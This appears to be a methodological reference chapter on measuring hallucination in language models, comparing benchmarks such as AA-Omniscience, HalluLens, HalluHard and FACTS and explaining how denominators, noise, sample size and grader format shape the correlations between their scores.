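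The grading looks fairly stable. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found a standard deviation in the index below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be less than half a point on the published scale. Repeated runs can't reveal a consistent mistake, though. The grader's instructions contain at least one inconsistency: "100.2 million" counts as correct when the key has 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the key has 28.

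### The same answers, ranked three ways

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% at launch. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, had 16% and 26%. It is easy to read these numbers as saying that GPT-5 was wrong four times out of five. But its 81% applies only to the 61% of questions it didn't get right:

GPT-5: 0.81 × (100% − 39%) ≈ 49% of all questions answered wrongly

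Haiku: 0.26 × (100% − 16%) ≈ 22% of all questions answered wrongly

Haiku still looks better, though its advantage has shrunk from 55 points to 27. The order changes with a third denominator, the number of questions each model tried. The table adds two other models from the launch, and its last column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of answers not correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
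|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Most of the table comes from the published accuracies and rates, and the other figures for Claude 4.1 Opus follow from its accuracy and its index of 4.8. Haiku goes from the best of the four to the worst. Rounding could explain its two-point deficit against GPT-5, but not its eight-point deficit against Grok 4. Haiku often abstained, and when it answered, it was wrong more often than right.

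Each of these fractions is valid for a different purpose. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last column, while someone estimating how many false statements a service will produce in a day needs the share of all questions. The published rate describes what a model does when it doesn't have the answer, which is closest to what this reference calls ignorance.

People sometimes confuse different ways of calculating a hallucination rate. The article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those figures don't fit that description, because if 54% of a model's answers are correct, at most 46% can be wrong.

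### Rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with version 1.1, from October 2026, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, and the index is now called the Net Score. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

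Hallucination rates on the new version differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November. The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

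These rates need the same conversion as the older ones. If *N* is the Net Score divided by 100 and *H* is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then

accuracy = (*N* + *H*) / (1 + *H*)

Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of all questions correctly and about 17% wrongly, for a Net Score of 48. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly, for a Net Score of 54. Opus could probably answer more of the questions, but it also guessed much more often when it couldn't.

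Comparisons over time are harder because the questions changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on the old questions had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the new questions, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's models started guessing more between September and November.

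OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the company's launch post and found a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later that day. The same revision lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the model's performance. Within about a week, readers could find hallucination rates of 2% and 51% for the same model. The newer model did better than its predecessor on both tests, but the two percentages should not be compared directly.

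A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On the old version in September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. The simplest way for a model to score that low is to answer very few questions.

Version 1.1 looks reliable in the psychologists' sense. Across 86 models, Net Scores on the public and private questions correlated at .991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. In the first version, Jackson and colleagues had picked the public questions partly so that results on them would match the full set, and if the firm did that again, the correlation somewhat overstates the reliability. Even so, if the Net Score correlates weakly with some other benchmark, noise is unlikely to be the reason.

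The firm's Intelligence Index, an obvious control for general ability, already contains part of what the researcher is trying to separate from it. AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, reversed, makes up another 5%.

### Questions about things that don't exist

HalluLens has three tasks of its own. For the short-question task, Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty by how central each page is in the web of links, which they used as a guide to how often its content appears in training text. They drew 500 pages from each level and had a language model write one question per page. The software generates a new set of 5,000 questions for each evaluation so that models can't memorise the answers. One example question is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951.

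The second task requires long answers, such as a description of a cyclone's effects on Réunion. Its precision score is the share of claims that are correct. The third task uses questions about invented things, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* or a printer from the "JetPrintIMIO" brand. The right response is to admit not knowing of the thing, and the score is the "false acceptance rate", the share of responses that describe it anyway.

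Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024. These five show how much the results varied:

| Model | Refused short questions | Wrong, when it answered | Precision of long answers | Described invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 71% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 45% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 45% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 39% | 86% |

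GPT-4o had the most accurate long answers of the 13 models and got the most short questions right, but it made up a description for 42% of the invented things. Llama 3.1 8B got the fewest short questions right and had the second-best score on invented things.

That second-best score is somewhat suspect because Llama 3.1 8B also refused 83% of the questions about real things, so it may be refusing nearly everything unfamiliar. Replying "I don't know of that" is a fault in the first task but the ideal answer in the third, so a model could avoid ever describing an invented animal by refusing every question.

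### How scoring creates or destroys a correlation

Some algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses with probability *g*, and its guesses are always wrong. The four common ways of scoring its errors then give four different quantities:

- Counting "I don't know" as wrong: 1 − *k*
- Wrong answers as a share of all questions: (1 − *k*)*g*
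- Wrong answers as a share of attempts: (1 − *k*)*g* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*)
- Wrong answers as a share of answers not correct: *g*

The first score measures only how much the model doesn't know, and the last measures only how readily it guesses. The middle two depend on both. In practice the separation isn't perfect, because some guesses are right and because the questions a strong model misses are harder than those a weak model misses. But *k* and *g* seem to behave differently. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were clearly more accurate but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates.

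Suppose a researcher compares plain accuracy on SimpleQA with the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and finds no correlation. The first score depends mostly on *k* and the second mostly on *g*, so the result shows only that knowledgeable models aren't especially cautious, not that the two benchmarks capture separate kinds of hallucination. If the researcher had compared *g* on both tests, cautious models would probably have done well on both, whatever the questions were about.

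The HalluLens scores show how large this effect can be. The table below uses Bang and colleagues' published results for all 13 models. It gives the correlation between the models' ranking by errors on the short questions and their ranking by descriptions of invented things (the rank correlation).

| How the short questions are scored | Rank correlation with describing invented things |
|---|---|
| "I don't know" counts as wrong | .05 |
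| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | .62 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | .84 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers not correct | .86 |

Every row uses the same models and answers, but someone could report the first row to argue that ignorance and fabrication are unrelated, or the last to argue that they're the same thing.

Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of the difference. When refusals count as wrong, it ranks last of the 13 models, with 9% of the short questions right. It ranks first when models are scored by wrong answers as a share of all questions, with only 8%. It also did well on invented things, so it lowers the correlation under the first scoring method and raises it under the second.

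Neither .05 nor .86 is the true correlation. The .86 comes largely from refusals, which help a model on both tasks. Willingness to guess could itself be the shared property that the correlation measures. That reading is reasonable and fits the account of Kalai and colleagues, but it leaves out myths. And 13 models, several of them from the same family, are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

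A researcher should therefore choose the denominator before looking at correlations, and ideally report *k* and *g* separately. Benchmark builders can help by publishing the counts of all four grades, so that anyone can calculate the other fractions.

### Conversations with checked citations

HalluHard tests whether a model invents its evidence, which short questions can't show. Researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany built it. It has 950 opening questions, which cover legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. A second AI model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

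The researchers check whether each cited source exists and whether it supports what the model attributes to it. If a model cites a real paper for a finding that isn't in it, the citation passes the first check but fails the second, and it still counts as a hallucination.

The Decoder reports these overall rates for leading models of late 2025:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
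| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The separate checks are more useful here than the overall rate, which merges fabrication with a form of unfaithfulness. On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder describes the second fall as much smaller, which is true in proportion (about 65% against 82%) but not in percentage points (54 against 32). With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had nearly the same rate of bad references as Opus, at 6.4%, but a much higher rate of unsupported content, at 51.6%.

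Errors in the same conversation also depend on one another. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later, and hallucination rates generally rose as the conversation went on. Programming was the exception, perhaps because its follow-up questions became narrower. A model that repeats one invented court case three times has arguably made one error, so correlating only first-turn scores would be safer.

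The same team ran a side experiment with 350 short questions. Models tended to abstain when asked about entirely made-up things, and hallucinated much more often about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries. The researchers think a model has seen enough about the obscure things to start an answer but too little to get it right. If they are right, the HalluLens questions about invented animals and printers could make a model look safer than it would be when asked about a little-known paper. A set of benchmarks should include both kinds of question and score them separately.

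### Questions written without experts

A hallucination rate can also be wrong because of who designed the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that experts must be involved from the start, and that rates from benchmarks built without them lack validity. As evidence, they describe a dataset of their own that went wrong.

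The researchers collected 64 questions about American voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public material, and a physician then answered them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered all the questions, and software gave every answer 12 scores, including a total hallucination score.

On voting, the expert's answers scored 9.2 and the model's 11.0, so the model looked more prone to hallucination, as one would expect. On medicine, the physician's answers scored considerably worse than the model's. The software had found three times as many bare factual claims in the physician's answers and no references to evidence. The physician explained that doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients and, when the researchers pressed him, said he would cite "med school."

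This is good evidence that the scores were invalid for the medical answers. It's weaker evidence for the argument about who should write the questions, because the trouble came from a scoring rule that treated unsourced statements as suspect. A physician could have helped to write every question without changing that rule. The study also used one expert per subject and a model that was already old. The case does show that a benchmark's builders should run expert answers through their own scoring before they trust it, to check that it doesn't mark a doctor's answers as hallucinations.

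Benchmarks with short answers are less prone to this fault, since a date or a name has no tone for the grader to misread. But AI models wrote the questions for both AA-Omniscience and the short task in HalluLens, so both answer keys may contain errors. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the generated HalluLens answers and found that 2.8% were incorrect. That error rate hardly affects the score of a model that gets half the questions wrong. But Gemini 4 Carbon answers only about 5% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, and if that answer key were as faulty as the HalluLens one, more than half of those errors could come from the key.

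## Correlating benchmark scores across models

Once the benchmarks and their denominators are settled, the next step is to score the same models on all of them and see which scores rise and fall together. The procedure is short:

1. Key every score so that higher is better. Accuracies stay as they are, and hallucination rates change sign.
2. Rank the models on each benchmark and compute the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks.
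3. Put the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, labelling each benchmark by the failure it targets and the method it uses.
4. Compare the cells for the same failure measured by different methods with the cells for different failures.

For *n* models, with *d* as the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks, and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

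Correlating ranks is safer than correlating raw scores, because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another, and one very bad model can produce a high ordinary correlation by itself. But ranking counts a half-point gap between neighbouring models the same as a thirty-point gap.

High correlations both between tests of the same failure and between tests of different failures could reflect either a single property or general ability. High correlations only between tests of the same failure suggest separate properties. If both kinds of correlation are low, the low correlations between tests of different failures are no evidence that the failures differ, because even tests of the same failure don't correlate well.

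### Nine benchmarks from 2024

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) proposes ranking models by how well other models' answers support theirs. Its appendix contains a correlation matrix for nine hallucination benchmarks. The models are small, open and old (Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B are typical), so the numbers are out of date, but the matrix is good for practising how to read one.

Six of the nine benchmarks form a small multitrait-multimethod matrix, with tasks as the traits instead of failures. Three are HaluEval tests of whether a model can recognise hallucinated text in question answering, summaries and dialogue. The other three cover the same tasks with different methods. TriviaQA consists of factual questions, CNN-DM rates news summaries with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and FaithDial uses dialogues that people edited to remove hallucinations. Bold type marks correlations between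 two tests of the same task.

| | TriviaQA | CNN-DM | FaithDial | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM | .15 | | | | |
| FaithDial | .13 | −.05 | | | |
| HaluEval questions | **.27** | −.05 | −.03 | | |
| HaluEval summaries | .40 | **.33** | −.22 | .30 | |
| HaluEval dialogue | .50 | .37 | **−.13** | .20 | .67 |

The three bold cells, which pair tests of the same task, average .16. The six cells that pair a HaluEval test with another benchmark's test of a different task also average .16, so tests of the same task correlate no more strongly than tests of different tasks. The three HaluEval tests average .39 with one another, and their shared format is an obvious possible explanation.

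The correlations are low in both groups here. *CrossCheckGPT* gives the usual explanation for low correlations, that each benchmark captures a different aspect of hallucination. That may be true, but the matrix doesn't support it, because even two tests of what seems to be the same aspect correlate weakly. Regrouping the benchmarks by type of failure wouldn't give a better answer, since TruthfulQA is the only one that tests misconceptions and none of the nine tests fabrication.

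The average correlation across all 36 pairs of benchmarks is .06. XSum, which measures the factual accuracy of summaries, accounts for much of this low average. It correlates at −.72 with TriviaQA, −.68 with HaluEval dialogue, and −.70 with the overall ranking of the models, although its own scores contribute to that ranking. If a questionnaire item showed this pattern, a psychologist would first check whether it had been scored in reverse, and the same error could explain XSum's results.

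The description of XSum in the appendix has higher scores as better, like the rest, so there is no direct evidence of a keying error. The negative correlations could also be real. A weak model that copies sentences from an article will produce a faithful summary, and a stronger one that rewrites the article has more chances to get something wrong. But the direction matters a great deal to the average:

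| Treatment of XSum | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| As published | .06 |
| Left out | .18 |
| Reversed | .23 |

Reversing XSum, one of the nine benchmarks, would nearly quadruple the headline number, but it would not affect the clearest failure of convergence in the matrix. XSum and CNN-DM both test summaries, yet their scores correlate at −.03 as published and .03 with XSum reversed.

The number of models is a bigger problem. *CrossCheckGPT* lists ten open models for its text experiments, but its printed correlations fit nine. With nine untied ranks, every correlation must be a multiple of 1/60, and all 36 values are consistent with that. Two of them, .40 and .63, can't come from ten untied ranks.

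With nine models, a rank correlation must be above about .70 or below about −.70 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only one of the 36 correlations does, the −.72 between XSum and TriviaQA, and about two would be expected by chance alone. TruthfulQA correlates at .63 with HaluEval dialogue and at −.50 with HaluEval questions, but neither correlation is significant, so it would be a mistake to look for a reason for the difference.

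### Google's four tests of factuality

The more recent paper *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on four kinds of factual accuracy. The grounding test checks whether a long answer stays within a supplied document, so it measures unfaithfulness. The parametric test requires the model to recall facts from memory, all confirmed in Wikipedia, so it combines falsehood and ignorance. The search test gives the model a search tool. The multimodal test consists of questions about images, such as which genus a butterfly belongs to.

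Ranking the 15 models on each test gives these correlations:

| | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | .54 | | |
| Parametric | .28 | .54 | |
| Search | .04 | −.10 | .23 |

The average correlation is .25. Some models rank very differently on different benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth at answering from memory and fourteenth at staying within a document (grounding). Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second at grounding and last with a search tool. The correlation of .28 between grounding and memory fits the expectation of Liu and colleagues that faithfulness to documents and accuracy about the world can vary separately.

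The correlation of .54 between grounding and image scores depends on how the image answers are graded. An answer counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, the reference facts or common knowledge. Cheng and colleagues report these two criteria separately, and the second is closer to what people mean by hallucination. If the models are ranked only on avoiding contradictions, the correlation with grounding falls to .28. Part of the original correlation therefore came from something other than faithfulness to a source, perhaps thoroughness.

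The University of Hong Kong scored 37 models separately on factual and faithful hallucinations. Its main finding is that models control faithful hallucinations better than factual ones. This difference in averages isn't evidence of two properties, because every model could score 30 points lower on facts than on faithfulness while the ranking stayed identical on both.

### AA-Omniscience against HalluHard

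AA-Omniscience uses short questions and invites the model to answer that it doesn't know. HalluHard requires long answers with citations. If hallucination is a single property, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on the other.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 17 model configurations. The table compares the results for three of them, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with AA-Omniscience scores from late 2025. The AA-Omniscience scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for Gemini 3 Pro come from the article on Artificial Analysis's revamped index.

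| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience, wrong when it answered | HalluHard hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | about 43% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 81% | 56% | 64.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% | 79.5% |

The two published hallucination rates rank the three models in exactly opposite orders. Haiku has the lowest rate on one test and the highest on the other. The rank differences are 2, 0 and −2, so Σ*d*² is 8 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/24 = −1.

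The three models' reversed order on the two benchmarks is weak evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in six. The reversal also disappears when the denominators match. HalluHard mostly divides a model's hallucinated claims by all the claims it made that the judge could check, although programming answers pass or fail as a whole. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong. On that measure, the three models rank in the same order as on HalluHard, although GPT-5 and Haiku are too close to separate.

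Haiku often declines to answer on AA-Omniscience but has less chance to do so on HalluHard. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions than in long open-ended answers. So the two benchmarks' results differ mostly because AA-Omniscience measures caution and HalluHard measures accuracy, which is the problem of *g* and *k* from the previous section.

The same pattern appears between AA-Omniscience and the FACTS memory test, which both use short questions. Across four of the models with scores on both (Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus), FACTS accuracy correlates at about .95 with AA-Omniscience accuracy and at −.80 with the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, reversed so that higher is better. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the −.80 is not a finding about hallucination.

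The evidence is thinner for newer models. According to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis, the AA-Omniscience rate in June 2026 was 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. People have reported that Fable 5 wins on HalluHard, but the benchmark's paper dates from February and covers earlier models from the two companies, with rates of 77.1% for GLM-4.7 and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

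That result is consistent with the reports but can't confirm them. A company can change how readily its models guess from one version to the next, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even if the reversal is real, someone would need to redo the comparison with matching denominators before treating it as evidence that ignorance and invented citations are separate failures.

### How noise lowers a correlation

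Low correlations have a dull explanation that researchers should rule out first, which is that the scores are noisy. Suppose each score is a true value plus random error, and the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated. The errors then add nothing to how the scores move together, but they do add to how much each score varies. The observed correlation shrinks accordingly:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

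Dividing by the square root undoes the shrinkage. If two benchmarks correlate at .30 and each has a reliability of .57, the corrected correlation is

.30 / √(.57 × .57) = .30 / .57 ≈ .53

A correlation of .30 suggests two largely different properties, while .53 suggests they have a fair amount in common. Psychologists have used this correction for over a century. It is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. It can give a wrong estimate if the errors are correlated, for instance because the same AI grader makes the same mistakes on both benchmarks.

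How reliable a benchmark's results appear depends on which parts of the evaluation are repeated. Results on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions agree almost perfectly, but the same firm ran both sets in the same way. Desai and colleagues made a stricter comparison, between their own model rankings and those of HELM, an older evaluation that had used many of the same benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at .74 on average across ten benchmarks. They correlated at .25 on four others that required answers in an exact format, probably because HELM showed the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues did not.

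Those are correlations between two runs of the same benchmark. If two different benchmarks each had a reliability of .74, a true correlation of .50 between them would appear as .37. If each had a reliability of .25, it would appear as about .13, roughly what the small matrix from *CrossCheckGPT* shows.

Noise of this kind can't explain the low correlations in FACTS, or at least not the part of the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions. Cheng and colleagues published a 95% interval for every score, so it is possible to estimate the reliability directly. The multimodal test has the widest intervals relative to the spread of the models. Its error variance is about 3, and the variance of the scores is about 67:

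reliability ≈ 1 − 3/67 ≈ .96

The other three tests do better. Correcting for reliabilities this high would raise the average correlation only from .25 to about .26.

The intervals don't account for mistakes by the AI judge. On the multimodal test, the judge's estimates of how many essential facts each answer covered correlated at only .64 with human ratings of the same answers. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over some 1,500 questions, but if the judge consistently scored one company's writing style too low, that error wouldn't cancel out.

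*BenchBrowser* (2026) allows for noise without a formula. It measures how well the ranking of models on a full benchmark agrees with their ranking on a subset of the same benchmark, averaged over 50 random trials. This average is the most agreement one could reasonably expect from a different set of questions about the same skill, so only a shortfall below it counts as evidence of low convergent validity. The shortfall was small for some of the skills it examined, but for others it was large enough to reverse the order of models, even though the questions were on the right topic.

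### Too few models, and too closely related

Correcting for reliability does nothing about the number of models. These are approximate 95% intervals around an observed correlation of .30:

| Models | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −.45 | .80 |
| 15 | −.25 | .70 |
| 30 | −.07 | .60 |
| 86 | .09 | .48 |

With nine models, an observed correlation of .30 is consistent with a strong positive relation, no relation or a moderately negative one. Even with 30 models, the confidence interval includes zero. Correcting for unreliability widens the interval. With 20 models and reliabilities of .57, the corrected interval runs from about −.29 to 1.15, beyond the maximum possible correlation of 1.

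The intervals also depend on the models being independent of one another, which they usually aren't. The ten models in *CrossCheckGPT* include four versions of Llama 2, five versions of Mistral 7B, and Falcon. If versions of the same base model share most of its knowledge and tendencies, the effective sample size is closer to three than to ten.

HalluHard's legal and programming questions make a good test of convergence for fabrication, because the judge checks citations in the legal answers and looks for invented packages and functions in the programming answers. Across the 15 configurations without web search, legal and programming scores correlate at .86, with an interval of roughly .6 to .95. The six correlations among all four subject areas range from .72 to .96.

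That apparent agreement is much stronger than any in FACTS, but the 15 configurations come from six developers. Six of the configurations are versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and some differ only in whether OpenAI's reasoning mode was on. A developer's small model tends to be worse than its large model at everything, so including several models from one family increases the agreement between benchmarks.

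Keeping only one leading model per developer leaves GPT-5.2 with reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek Reasoner, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. The correlation between legal and programming scores falls to .66, with an interval from about −.3 to .96. DeepSeek Reasoner causes much of the fall because it ranks fourth of the six on law and last on programming, where 74.6% of its answers contained a hallucination.

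Neither figure is quite right. Dropping nine configurations loses information, since two models from the same developer can differ. A better analysis would keep all the configurations and compute the interval by resampling whole developers, so that the six GPT configurations are included or left out together. The resulting interval would probably be closer to the wide one.

### Narrow ranges

Correlations also shrink when the models are too alike. If every model scores between 90% and 93%, the differences between them are mostly error, however strongly the underlying properties are related. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of .90 for a mixed group of models, so that true differences account for 90 units of variance and error for 10. In a group with half the spread of true scores, the true variance falls to a quarter and the error stays the same:

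22.5 / (22.5 + 10) ≈ .69

The benchmark hasn't changed, but its reliability has dropped from .90 to .69. This is one reason a study of only the leading models can find little agreement between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues guarded against this by excluding four benchmarks where the gap between the best model and the median one was under .05 on a normalised scale.

Including both very weak and very strong models widens the range of scores and raises nearly every correlation, because weak models do badly on most tasks. A researcher can therefore get a high or low correlation from the same benchmarks by choosing which models to include, and should make that choice before seeing the results.

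Picking models by their total score is worse, because it can create a negative correlation where none exists. Spark 4.0 Ultra, at the bottom of HKU's table, scores 19 on facts and 64 on faithfulness, while the three models just above it score 32 or 33 on facts and 56 to 60 on faithfulness. These four were selected for having similar low totals, so a model that scores higher on one measure must score lower on the other. The pattern is therefore not evidence that models trade one ability for the other. A study restricted to the top ten of a combined leaderboard has the same problem.

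### Same questions, different order

All this assumes that a model answers a given question the same way every time. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They ran 16 open models repeatedly on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, changing only the presentation. For most benchmarks, they shuffled either the answer options or the worked examples before the question. They reworded the questions only on Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark based on Wikipedia.

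They called the result "prompt multiplicity" and measured it in two ways. A benchmark's ambiguity is the share of its questions on which a model gives different answers under at least two of the presentations. A question's self-consistency is the chance that two random presentations produce the same answer. They treated a question as stable if its self-consistency was at least 0.8.

The table covers the largest model from each of six families. The middle column is the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across presentations, in percentage points.

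| Benchmark | Accuracy | Variation in accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 20–39% | 0.8–1.3 | 17–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 35–50% | 0.8–1.4 | 37–47% |
| Med-HALT (medical questions) | 28–35% | 0.2–0.6 | 31–61% |

On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% however the questions were presented, but it changed its answers to about 60% of them. Its accuracy stayed steady because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy but changed its answers to only 31% of the questions.

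The ambiguity figures are somewhat alarming because of how ambiguity is defined. One odd answer among many makes a question ambiguous, so running more presentations can raise the figure but never lower it. The models are also old, and the newest are from the Llama 3 family. Current models are probably steadier, though these results don't show by how much.

The ambiguity matters less for correlations across models than it might seem, because correlations use total scores, which were stable. It matters more when models have similar scores. On Med-HALT, four of the six models in the table scored between 28.2% and 29.0%, and their scores varied by 0.4 to 0.6 points with presentation alone. Shuffling the answer options could put those four in almost any order. If a study ranked the six models against another benchmark, more than half of its ranks would be close to random. Averaging several presentations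 per model would be an easy remedy.

The effect is much larger when researchers sort individual errors into types. One question describes a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease and asks for the right drug. Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got it wrong, so an ordinary benchmark counts their errors as the same. But when Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B switched between drugs, as a guesser would, while Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, every time.

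The mix of stable and unstable errors also differs between benchmarks. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, as one would expect from popular misconceptions. Med-HALT had far more unstable errors, and Wiki-FACTOR fell in between. A low correlation between TruthfulQA and Med-HALT might therefore reflect a real difference between repeating a myth and guessing. A researcher could test this directly by scoring each model's stable and unstable errors separately on each benchmark, then checking whether stable errors on one benchmark correlate more strongly with stable errors on the other than with unstable errors on the same benchmark.

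## Ruling out shared format and general ability

Scores on two hallucination benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks share a format or an AI grader, or because stronger models do better on both. A researcher has to rule out both explanations before treating the correlation as evidence of a single property.

Shared format is a serious concern when comparing hallucination tests because AI models grade five of the eight tests in the working set. If a grader's stylistic preferences account for 30% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, the scores will correlate at .30 even if the failures they measure are unrelated.

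### How much the format matters

The broadest evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, who ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks (17 for capability and 39 for safety). They labelled each benchmark with the concept its builders said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

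Eight benchmarks were excluded first because of the narrow ranges and formatting problems described earlier. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than those with different labels, once summarisation was left out. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was .29 lower than for capability benchmarks. Tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) correlated at −.42.

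Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual questions, for the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model *m* answers question *i* correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − *b*ᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and then predicted whether each was correct. They scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is .5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the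 hidden answers better.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | .002 |
| Both reasoning | .016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | .011 |
| Both refusal | .021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | .062 |

Modeling separate abilities improved prediction no more for a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test than for two reasoning tests. The gains are small for every pair, even refusal and over-refusal, where scores tend to move in opposite directions, presumably because both versions of the model rely heavily on question difficulty. A gain of .01 is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing, and comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single figure.

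To test format directly, Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and tried to predict how strongly each pair correlates:

*r* = *a* + β₁*C* + β₂*F*

*C* records whether the two benchmarks share a concept and *F* whether they share a format. They coded format in two ways.

| Coding of format | Weight of shared concept (β₁) | Weight of shared format (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
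| Multiple choice, exact answer or AI grader | .138 | .275 |
| AI grader or anything else | −.058 | .526 |

With the second coding, whether an AI model graded the answers helped predict the correlation, and the concept added nothing to the prediction. The gap between the two weights was larger for models released from October 2024 onward (.84) than for earlier ones (.43), so older models don't explain it. The gap also stayed the same when a second AI grader re-marked four of the benchmarks.

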